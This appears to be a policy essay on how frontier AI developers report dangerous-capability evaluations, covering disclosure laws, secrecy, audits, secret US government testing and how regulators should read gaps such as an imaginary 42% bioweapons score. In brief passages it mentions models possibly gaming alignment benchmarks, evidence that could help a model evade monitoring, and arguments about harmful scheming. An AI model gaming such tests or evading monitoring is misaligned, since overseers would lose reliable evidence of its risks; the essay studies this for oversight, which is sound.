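To satisfy Annex XI, the developer might explain that the model answered 120 open-ended questions, scored 46% against a mark of 50%, and may have lost points for correct answers in an unusual form. The Code would also require it to describe the prompts and tools, report the score without safeguards and the experts' results, and attach five random answers. For another laboratory to repeat the test, the developer would need to share all the questions, the grading instructions, the exact model version and the settings. None of the five sets of rules requires a developer to publish all of this.

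SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still apply to the three sentences. If the model scored low only because it refused a quarter of the questions, the sentences could be misleading together even if each is true. But the attorney general would first have to discover the refusals, and nothing in the published summary would prompt a search for them. A whistleblower might reveal them, since SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers.

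### How much detail should the law demand?

The argument for detailed mandates is that voluntary reporting has been uneven. Even OpenAI's o3 report gave much more detail on one biology test than on another, and xAI published little about its models' safety before August 2025. A legal minimum would make reports easier to compare. It would also protect careful companies, because developers that disclose a weakness now attract criticism that silent competitors avoid.

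Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest developers. SB 53's full requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. Any company may copy METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which has sections on evaluation standards and model reports. Describing a test also costs far less than running it. Cost is a stronger objection to outside audits, which Desai warns could shut out smaller firms if the process is expensive.

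A more serious worry is that lawmakers will set a standard before anyone knows what a good one looks like. UK AISI warns that the science is still young, and legislation is slow. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, o3 was among OpenAI's best models, and the act will take effect after the release of GPT-6.2. If lawmakers in early 2025 had required every developer to report results on the single-answer version of the virology test, they would have locked in the format on which o3 looked no better than o1.

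That example is a reason not to prescribe particular tests by law, but it is only a weak objection to requiring developers to describe the tests they chose. The number of questions, the model version, the active safeguards and the limit on attempts will matter for almost any new test. The Code mostly takes this approach of requiring description. Its requirement for "state-of-the-art" methods can become stricter as methods improve, but it leaves companies and the AI Office to argue about which methods qualify.

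Under either kind of law, a company can paste the phrase "state-of-the-art elicitation" into every report, and a busy official may accept it. This kind of box-ticking is harder when developers must hand over evidence instead of only making statements. For example, an official can check a claim that grading was careful by reading five random answers with their marks. The Code's samples are therefore more useful than their small number suggests, if AI Office staff have time to read them.

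Penalties could also make reports less candid. A company whose lawyers expect every admission to appear in a lawsuit may delete a warning like the one Anthropic gave about its DNA-screening task, especially if the law requires only a summary. Giving the full account to a regulator confidentially reduces that risk, but leaves little for independent researchers to examine, and they found many of the faults in past reports.

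## What may be kept secret, and who can check it?

A developer sometimes has good reason to keep part of an evaluation secret. Publishing a full test of knowledge about biological weapons, with answers, could teach readers some of what the test was designed to detect. That risk can justify withholding a pathogen's name, but not the number of questions. When a report omits both without explanation, readers can't tell which omission was necessary.

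### Four reasons for secrecy

The table sets out the main reasons for withholding information and how far each one reaches.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Names of pathogens, laboratory steps, working jailbreaks, weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Number of questions and test runs, model version, safeguards in use, graders' qualifications |
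| Leaks into training data | Most of the questions, the answers and the grading instructions | One sample question, the answer format, who wrote the test, how well people did |
| Commercial secrets | Scaffold code, training methods, a supplier's private test | Limits on time and tokens, hours spent on elicitation, the score |
| Legal exposure | Legal advice, other people's confidential information | Bad results, faults in the test |

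The number of test runs is the clearest example of a detail that doesn't help attackers. Someone planning to break into a network gains nothing from learning that testers made 12 attempts instead of three, but readers need the number to judge how much chance could have affected the result. UK AISI published it for Zero Energy, along with the median cost of a run. Whether to publish the cost is harder to decide, because a low figure might tempt a criminal to try an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests calls this an attention hazard, meaning that publicity about a possible misuse can encourage it. But companies also need to know how little an attack now costs when they decide how much to spend on their defences.

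Elicitation is the most disputed case. A detailed description of a scaffold might help an attacker get more out of a model, and competitors might copy it. Many of the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wanted these details published anyway, but there was too little agreement for the Forum to recommend it. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours they spent improving the model's performance and the general techniques they used, such as giving it tools. Knowing the hours helps readers interpret a low score, which is much more reassuring after three weeks of work than after an afternoon, and doesn't show an attacker how to get more out of the model.

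If a developer publishes all its test questions, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then answer from memory. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this would usually cause a false alarm. Publishing the questions could also cause false reassurance if a company trained its model to refuse them in particular. If the developer publishes only one question from a 33-question test, memorising the answer could raise the score by only about 3 percentage points, and the developer can exclude that question from the score.

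Developers leave out many details to limit their legal exposure, but this seldom justifies the omission. The facts most likely to appear in a lawsuit, such as a failed safeguard or a badly run test, are often the ones that matter most for judging the risk. Omitting them can also create legal exposure, since California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Three tiers of disclosure

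Secrecy doesn't have to be all or nothing. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers for information from biological tests.

The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should also publish an example question, with anything hazardous blacked out, and the scores of any people who took the test.

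The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. They would also see the full description of the threat, the detailed methods, the elicitation techniques and a detailed interpretation of the results.

The private tier is for those who can act on the information, such as the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency. It covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. A developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

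The tiers would improve some reports. For example, the three reports from spring 2025 would each have needed a sample question. But the Forum would share elicitation details, and probably much of the reasoning about evidence, only within trusted networks. A developer could therefore follow the tiers and still leave the public unable to judge how hard it had looked for an ability or how it had got from a score to a level of risk. The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's members, the companies that would have to disclose the information.

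For eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list, the tier can depend on the result. This is sensible when a result exposes a weakness that others could exploit, but it makes omissions hard to interpret. If developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers will suspect a bad result when a detail is missing, even if the developer just didn't bother to write it down.

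Some of the Forum's experts proposed a useful rule that a developer should disclose more when it says a model lacks an ability than when it says the model has one. The developer has less to hide when the ability is absent, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

### Attestation

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the details they can't publish to an independent party. That party then attests to the details, which means stating publicly that it has checked them.

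The more specific an attestation is, the more useful it is. Suppose a developer has a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, like the one Deloitte wrote for Anthropic. If an outside expert writes only, "We reviewed the evaluation and support its findings," readers learn almost nothing. The expert could instead write, "We read all 33 questions and the graders' notes. Most questions ask for a plan with several steps. Two answers in the key were wrong, and correcting them would not change the conclusion." Readers would then learn whether the test required recall or planning, without learning anything dangerous.

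The statement should also include how much of the material the expert read. If three of the 33 questions were faulty, an expert who checked a random ten would miss all three about a third of the time.

An attestation covers only what the developer chose to show. An expert who confirms that one test was sound may never learn of another test with a worse result. To catch that, the expert would need to see a list of every test the developer ran, and preferably the plan it wrote beforehand. Readers also have to trust the expert, so the expert's independence matters as much as their skill.

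### What independent evaluators promise

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has written a standard called AEF-1 for its members' work. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard, along with some rules of its own.

SecureBio asks for two versions of each model it assesses, one as close as possible to the public version and one without safety training or filters. It discloses which versions it received and promises to tell readers if its access was too limited to assess an ability properly. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, listed the versions and dates.

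SecureBio accepts payment for some of its assessments and discloses which ones. It never accepts funding that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it has no authority to remove results for being unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers could easily do the same in their own reports.

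SecureBio withholds information as hazardous if it appears on a list of biological topics that models should refuse to discuss, or if outside advisers from universities, civil society or government consider it dangerous. Following a list like this makes it harder for an evaluator to hide an inconvenient result by claiming that it is hazardous.

The extra rules mostly protect the tests from leaks. SecureBio keeps some questions that it never shares and compares each model's score on them with its score on the rest. If a model scored 60% on 100 shared questions and 45% on 100 similar private ones, the gap would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the model had seen the shared questions. SecureBio also puts canary strings, unusual sequences of characters, into its test files. If one turns up elsewhere, the file has probably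 leaked. SecureBio gives companies only overall scores so that they can't train a model to do well on particular questions, and its agreements with them forbid training on any part of a test.

SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody can take its findings out of context, but only when SecureBio itself considers disclosure appropriate. The promises are also voluntary, and evaluators wrote the standard for themselves. Readers can check that some promises are kept, such as listing the versions tested, but they can't check whether SecureBio agreed to too many redactions.

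### The case for full audits

An evaluator that tests a finished model for a few weeks can't see how the company made its decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts get secure access to non-public information, check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditing has become a practical matter now that the companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year.

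They mainly argue that public reports, however detailed, cannot create enough trust. Many important facts are rightly confidential, and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. Public information also rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result, and only someone with access to the original records can find out. Financial auditors and penetration testers (people a company hires to break into its own systems) already handle sensitive information under agreed terms.

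They ask for access that goes well beyond questioning the model. Depending on the audit, it could include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read. Auditors would have to trust the summary, so this works only if someone has tested the system that writes it.

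Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at the fourth they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

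The first level matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend the second level, which uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no audit that a company commissions this year can rule out serious deception. It would help if auditors stated the level prominently in every report.

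An audit result can go out of date within days, because a company can change the model or the software around it. The proposal therefore also calls for each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Under this rule, a finding from SecureBio's tests about the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely refused requests, would have lapsed when OpenAI supplied the updated version.

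Companies would get a structured process for correcting factual errors, and the public version of a report could be a summary or partly redacted. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. This is a reason to look closely at the claim that outside audits are the right remedy, though it doesn't undermine the argument about hidden results.

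### How independent are the evaluators?

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. The most familiar problem is payment, because an evaluator that gets much of its income from one developer may worry about losing the next contract, even when no fee depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

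Working for free removes only part of the pressure on an outside evaluator, because the developer still decides whom to invite back. METR took no payment for its summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card, but readers can't see what, if anything, Anthropic changed in that summary.

Outside evaluators often have little time. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings. An evaluator can run many automated benchmarks in that time, but it can't recruit novices and watch them work in a laboratory for weeks. Evaluators with so little time therefore tend to run the kinds of test that developers can already run themselves.

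Developers can also influence what evaluators examine and publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public information usually depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A report might omit a subject because the evaluator found nothing of interest, because the contract excluded it, or because the developer objected. One sentence listing the subjects the contract excluded would help readers tell which reason applies, without revealing a secret.

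### Secret testing by governments

A government institute is an obvious candidate to check what developers withhold because it doesn't depend on them for income, but a government can also keep its own results secret. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told CAISI, the US testing centre, to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

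ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that publication had not resumed by 8 November. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. The centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI to include the words "Super Intelligence", has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or tone down findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

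NIST, the centre's parent institute, still publishes advice on methods, including November's draft on uplift studies. The US government thus advises others on how to report their tests while its own testing centre keeps its results private. UK AISI's account of Zero Energy suggests that this much secrecy is unnecessary, because AISI described its test in detail without publishing a guide to breaking into a network.

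The United States has also kept its rules for testing secret. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Under the framework, companies can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order states that this is not a licensing system. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House said in August it had completed the framework, but that it did not plan to publish the text and would share details only with participating companies.

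The press has reported some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and excludes open models, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. Three of the companies most likely to submit models have therefore seen at least a version of rules that are closed to everyone else. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect institutes such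 as UK AISI.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government sent it 132 pages of records that month, but these revealed the policy only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

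Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter and index, reports that the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages. They are the seven-page framework itself, a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal to release them by 6 November.

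The government's reasons for secrecy resemble those that companies give. It cited national security, confidential commercial information and legal privilege, among others. Commercial confidentiality is a plausible reason to withhold the partners' names, which came from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. Thresholds might also deserve protection if they reveal what American agencies know about hacking. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework seems weaker, since a rule about who decides, or how a company can object, would not help anyone attack a network. The government says it cannot separate out any part for release. A judge can read the withheld records in private and rule on that claim, and the ruling would work much like an attestation.

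A columnist at Semafor pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but concluded that the government probably has little to hide yet because the science is so new. If the science is that new, that is also a reason to publish the framework, since outside researchers could help improve it.

### Evidence first, or audits first?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Managing that risk will probably require industry-wide technical standards, but nobody yet knows enough to write them. Companies' claims about the risk are too vague for an auditor to prove right or wrong. For example, a company may report good scores on alignment benchmarks when nobody can tell whether its training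 merely taught the model to do well on them.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

More detailed reporting could help companies learn from one another. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' system cards for practical ideas and find too little detail to use. Commercial secrecy can therefore weaken safety work at every company.

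Publication also brings in scientists who work for none of the companies and have less to gain from moving fast. It lets outsiders judge the evaluators, too. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient.

METR published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

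The best argument for confidential review is that it can uncover things a company would never agree to publish. An auditor who has promised to keep secrets may see internal messages, failed tests and unreleased models. If every document might end up in a public report, the company's lawyers will hand over fewer of them. Publishing the evidence could therefore leave the investigator with much less of it, even if the public sees most of what the investigator saw. Brundage and colleagues also have a good answer for evidence that is dangerous in itself, since scientific curiosity does not justify publishing working instructions for a weapon.

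The choice depends partly on the claim. An auditor could verify a definite claim, such as the number of questions on which Opus 4 beat the experts. But the auditor could only give another opinion on whether Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, because CB-2 has no published pass mark, and readers would want to see the evidence behind that opinion.

How much may be kept secret also depends on the risk. Biological tests contain details that could help someone kill people, so more of the checking has to happen in confidential review. Evidence about loss of control is more often commercially sensitive, for example because it reveals how a company trains its models or monitors its agents. Some of this evidence could help a model or an intruder avoid detection, but a count of how often monitoring failed would not. Cotra has the stronger argument on loss of control, because an auditor who reviews a company's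 safeguards in private has no agreed standard to judge them by.

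## How can a regulator or auditor judge risk from an incomplete report?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 42% on a private test of 100 questions about making biological weapons. The developer had set its threshold at 50%, so it concludes that the model lacks the dangerous ability. It doesn't describe its elicitation or say how many times it ran the test.

A regulator or auditor who receives this imaginary report can estimate how wrong the score might be, ask for the missing details, rerun the test, look for other evidence, or assume the model may have the ability. Some of these responses cost much more than others, and most cases will need more than one.

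### How far could the score be from the truth?

Putting bounds on the result is easiest, because it takes only a calculator. If the developer ran the test once, Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of 33% to 52%, and the threshold is just inside it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 42% or lower about 7% of the time, so sampling error alone is a fairly weak reason to doubt the developer's conclusion.

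Poor elicitation is a much stronger reason. Better software and tools have raised some models' scores by far more than 10 points, and a gain of 10 would take this model to 52%. A model that could reach exactly 50% would score 42% or lower about 70% of the time if the test setup reduced its score by 10 points on average.

The table shows how the developer's answers could change the risk assessment. Each row changes one detail and otherwise assumes one run, no refusals and no further gain from better elicitation.

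| Missing detail | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Ten runs: the range could be as narrow as 39% to 45% | One run: 33% to 52% |
| Safeguards during the test | Off, with no refusals: 33% to 52% | On, with 20 refusals: 52.5% of the other 80 questions right (42% to 63%) |
| Prompts and tools | Weeks of work, and the last changes added nothing: 33% to 52% | One plain prompt, with 10 points to gain: 52% (42% to 62%) |

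The number of runs could matter, since ten runs might bring the whole range below 50%. But the range narrows that much only in the best case, where every question is equally hard for the model. In the worst case, ten runs leave the range unchanged.

Extra runs also can't make up for poor elicitation. In that best case, the chance that the poorly elicited model scores 42% or lower would rise from about 70% to about 90% with ten runs, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer. Elicitation, which includes the safeguards, is therefore the missing detail that could change the decision most, and the regulator should ask about it first.

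The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. The 8-point gap in this example is too small to serve as that margin. On 100 questions, a model has to score 40% or lower for the top of its 95% range to fall below 50%. If the regulator allows another 10 points for poor elicitation, the model has to score 30% or lower. The 10 points are an assumption, and a regulator would do better to base the allowance on the gains from better elicitation that testers have measured on similar tasks.

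### Getting better evidence

Asking for the missing details requires little except time. In the EU, the AI Office can start with an informal "structured dialogue". If it then makes a formal request, it must specify the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to *Article 91*, the European Commission's guide to that part of the AI Act.

A regulator could ask the developer for the score without safeguards, the hours spent on elicitation, and the score before and after the last round of elicitation. A general request to describe the elicitation will probably get a vague answer. If the last week of tuning raised the score from 41% to 42%, another 10 points are less likely than if it raised the score from 30% to 42%. An auditor usually can't compel the developer to answer, but can decline to endorse the conclusion without an answer.

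Rerunning the test takes more money and more access. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to test a model and can request access to the model through its programming interface or source code. Repeating the developer's setup would mostly confirm the 42%, so keeping the same 100 questions and improving the setup would be more useful.

Suppose the new setup gets 14 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 4 wrong that the old one got right, raising the score to 52%. If the two setups were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time, so the testers would have decent evidence that the developer's elicitation didn't bring out the model's full ability.

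Showing that a model is below the threshold takes more questions. If the true rate is 42%, testers need about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%. Experts would have to write 200 more, and good questions about biological weapons are slow and expensive to write.

Other evidence may already exist, such as public benchmarks, red-teaming or results for older models. Older models' results can be especially informative. If a clearly weaker older model scored 48% on the same private test after careful elicitation, the new model's 42% probably reflects how it was tested more than its ability.

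Evidence borrowed from another setting may depend on conditions that don't hold in the new one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined whether a customer, RobotCorp, could rely on Google DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of harmful scheming. The argument covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight. A customer gets the model without that oversight, so it can't simply adopt the conclusion. Several tests can also share a fault. If the developer ran five tests with the same poor scaffold, low scores on all five are not much more reassuring than a low score on one.

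Finally, a regulator or auditor can treat the dangerous ability as not ruled out, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of their own models. They can do this at once, without the developer's cooperation. However, the resulting safeguards may be unnecessary, and they will block some legitimate researchers as well as attackers.

Extra safeguards are worthwhile if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, *L* is the expected loss from releasing such a model without them, and *C* is the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. If *L* is 20 times *C*, safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%. A regulator who can't rule out a 10-point shortfall in elicitation will struggle to justify an estimate of 5% or lower.

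### When should a reader assume the worst?

The developer may have left its elicitation methods out of the report because they were embarrassing. Two economists worked out in 1981 when a reader should draw that conclusion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but can say as little as they like.

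If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers who understand this put the true number on every box that contains apples. Under these conditions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

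In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any facts the firm withholds are very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

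The argument depends on disclosure being free. Otherwise, a firm with fairly good news may stay silent to avoid the cost, so silence no longer implies the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) analyses firms whose costs vary unpredictably. Full disclosure can still be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by acting differently, but only if buyers treat a silent firm's product as worthless. The paper proves that whenever an equilibrium with some silent firms also exists, the full-disclosure equilibrium fails a test of whether buyers' beliefs are credible.

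A developer may also report nothing about a stronger evaluation setup because it never tried one. Suppose there are 100 developers with one model each, and half of the models would score much higher with a stronger setup. Eighty of the developers have tried one. The 40 who found no gain publish that result, and the 40 who found a large gain publish nothing. The other 20 have no result to publish, but 10 of their models would also have gained. Of the 60 silent developers, 50 (83%) have a model that would score much higher.

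If only 20 of the 100 had tried a stronger setup, the same calculation gives 50 of 90 silent developers, or 56%, which is barely more than the half a reader would have assumed anyway. Silence is therefore more informative when a law or common practice makes it likely that the developer tried a stronger setup. If every developer had to try one, a missing result would be very suspicious.

Milgrom's regulator must also be able to tell that something is missing. A reader can notice that a report omits the number of runs, but not that it omits a test the developer never mentioned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about evaluators working with a developer on private material, proposes a partial remedy. Their contract could let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work, so that readers would know findings existed.

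Finally, the disclosure has to be checkable. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is undefined. A claim of "state-of-the-art elicitation" has the same problem unless the developer also reports the hours, tools and results.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Even if all these conditions hold, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The closer the guess was, the more the receiver earned, while the sender earned more the higher it was.

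In theory, senders should show every number above 1. If receivers treated silence as an average number, they would guess 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 would do better to show it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so senders with a 3 would show it too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so senders with a 2 would also show it. Only senders with a 1 would stay silent, so receivers should read silence as a 1.

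When people played the game, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Staying silent was therefore in the senders' interest, because a sender holding a 2 gains by hiding it if receivers guess above 2 when they see nothing.

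This was a simple laboratory game with small stakes, and a professional regulator should be more suspicious than a volunteer. But regulators may get little of the feedback that helped the volunteers. They rarely learn what a vague report left out, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether they trusted the wrong report.

Food labels show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that when nutrition labelling is voluntary, makers of better products disclose and makers of worse ones often don't. If shoppers assumed the worst of every unlabelled product, more makers of worse products would have a reason to label them.

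Their own experiment shows that readers can also be too cautious. Participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing only each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. People who saw both measures of quality also avoided them, but handed over only about 58% of decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. A regulator might likewise keep doubting a model after the developer has supplied good evidence.

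A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way to do this for evaluation reports is to use a standard form, on which an unanswered question leaves a visible blank.

### Reading the silences in the 42% report

None of this research was about AI safety reports, so applying it to the 42% score is an inference. The developer must know how many times it ran the test and could easily publish the number without helping an attacker, so if the report omits it, a reader should assume one run. A reader should also assume that the developer spent little time on elicitation if the report doesn't give the hours, because a developer that had spent three weeks on it would have good reason to say so.

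Publishing the scaffold's code could help attackers or competitors, so a reader can conclude very little from its absence. The developer may never have tested the model under a stronger setup, so the absence of that result should count against the developer mainly if others routinely publish one. Some developers report related details. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers records flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

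If the elicitation effort was bad enough, the model's best performance could be almost anywhere above 42%, so assuming the worst about elicitation doesn't produce a corrected score. An auditor who makes that assumption has reason to treat the ability as not ruled out, but can't conclude from it that the model has crossed the threshold.

The developer may also have left out the detail for an innocent reason, such as copying the headings of its last report or never thinking to include it. These explanations become much less likely if the regulator asks directly for the hours and the score without safeguards and the developer gives neither an answer nor a reason, because it then knows that someone has noticed the gap. Its failure to answer is much stronger evidence of bad news than the original omission.

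A developer with a good reason for withholding information can give the reason without revealing the information. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a disclosure scale that includes this option. At one level, researchers register that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen. Readers shouldn't hold a gap explained this way against the developer unless the reason is implausible.

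### Who should bear the burden of proof?

If the evidence is still inconclusive after all the questions and reruns, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that has to prove danger must let the developer sell the 42% model as it is. If the developer has to prove safety instead, it must delay the release or add stronger safeguards.

Several other industries put the burden on the operator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the examples of nuclear power plants, rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Before such a launch or experiment, regulators must be assured that the risk assessment was thorough and the risks are low. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The developer in the example, by contrast, chose its own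 threshold of 50%.

Operators often meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For the imaginary model, the argument might run as follows:

1. The model scored 42% on the test.
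2. Better elicitation would not take it to 50%, even allowing for sampling error.
3. A model below 50% on this test could not significantly help an attacker.
4. The model is therefore safe to release without extra safeguards.

The developer has supplied evidence only for the first step. Setting out the argument makes this gap obvious, which is the main attraction of the method. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for a similar gap. The framework gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

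European rules put part of the burden of proof on developers and part on the European Commission. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. But under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can request new risk-reduction measures where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and an unexplained 42% may not be enough to establish that concern. The Commission can separately ask the developer to meet its documentation duties, which may be easier.

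The best reason to put the burden on the developer is that it already has the model, the questions and the test logs, so it can fill most gaps far more easily than a regulator can. The developer also has little reason to test carefully if a low score from a poor test is enough for release.

Some safe models would fail, however. Suppose the regulator accepts only a score whose 95% range ends below 50%. On a 100-question test, a model with a true rate of 42% would fail about six times in ten, even with perfect elicitation. On a 300-question test it would fail about one time in five. The developer can make such failures less likely by writing a longer test, but that takes more time.

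A full safety case is more expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the costs of running many experiments, possibly monitoring the model after release, and losing business. For example, a developer whose safety case covers only AI research couldn't use the model to run a pharmaceutical company, however profitable that would be.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring a safety case before a project passes set thresholds, but concedes that nobody may be able to produce a watertight one for a very advanced model before training it. If so, requiring strict proof of safety would amount to a ban on such models. A regulator couldn't tell whether that was too cautious, because the evidence can't establish how dangerous they would be.

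Safety cases can also give false comfort. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and work less well when risks are numerous or hard to model. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", where writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They add that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test planes don't crash. The comparison is fair, but AI developers don't choose most of a model's abilities the way engineers choose the shape of a wing, so they will have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do. That makes the gaps in this report more serious.

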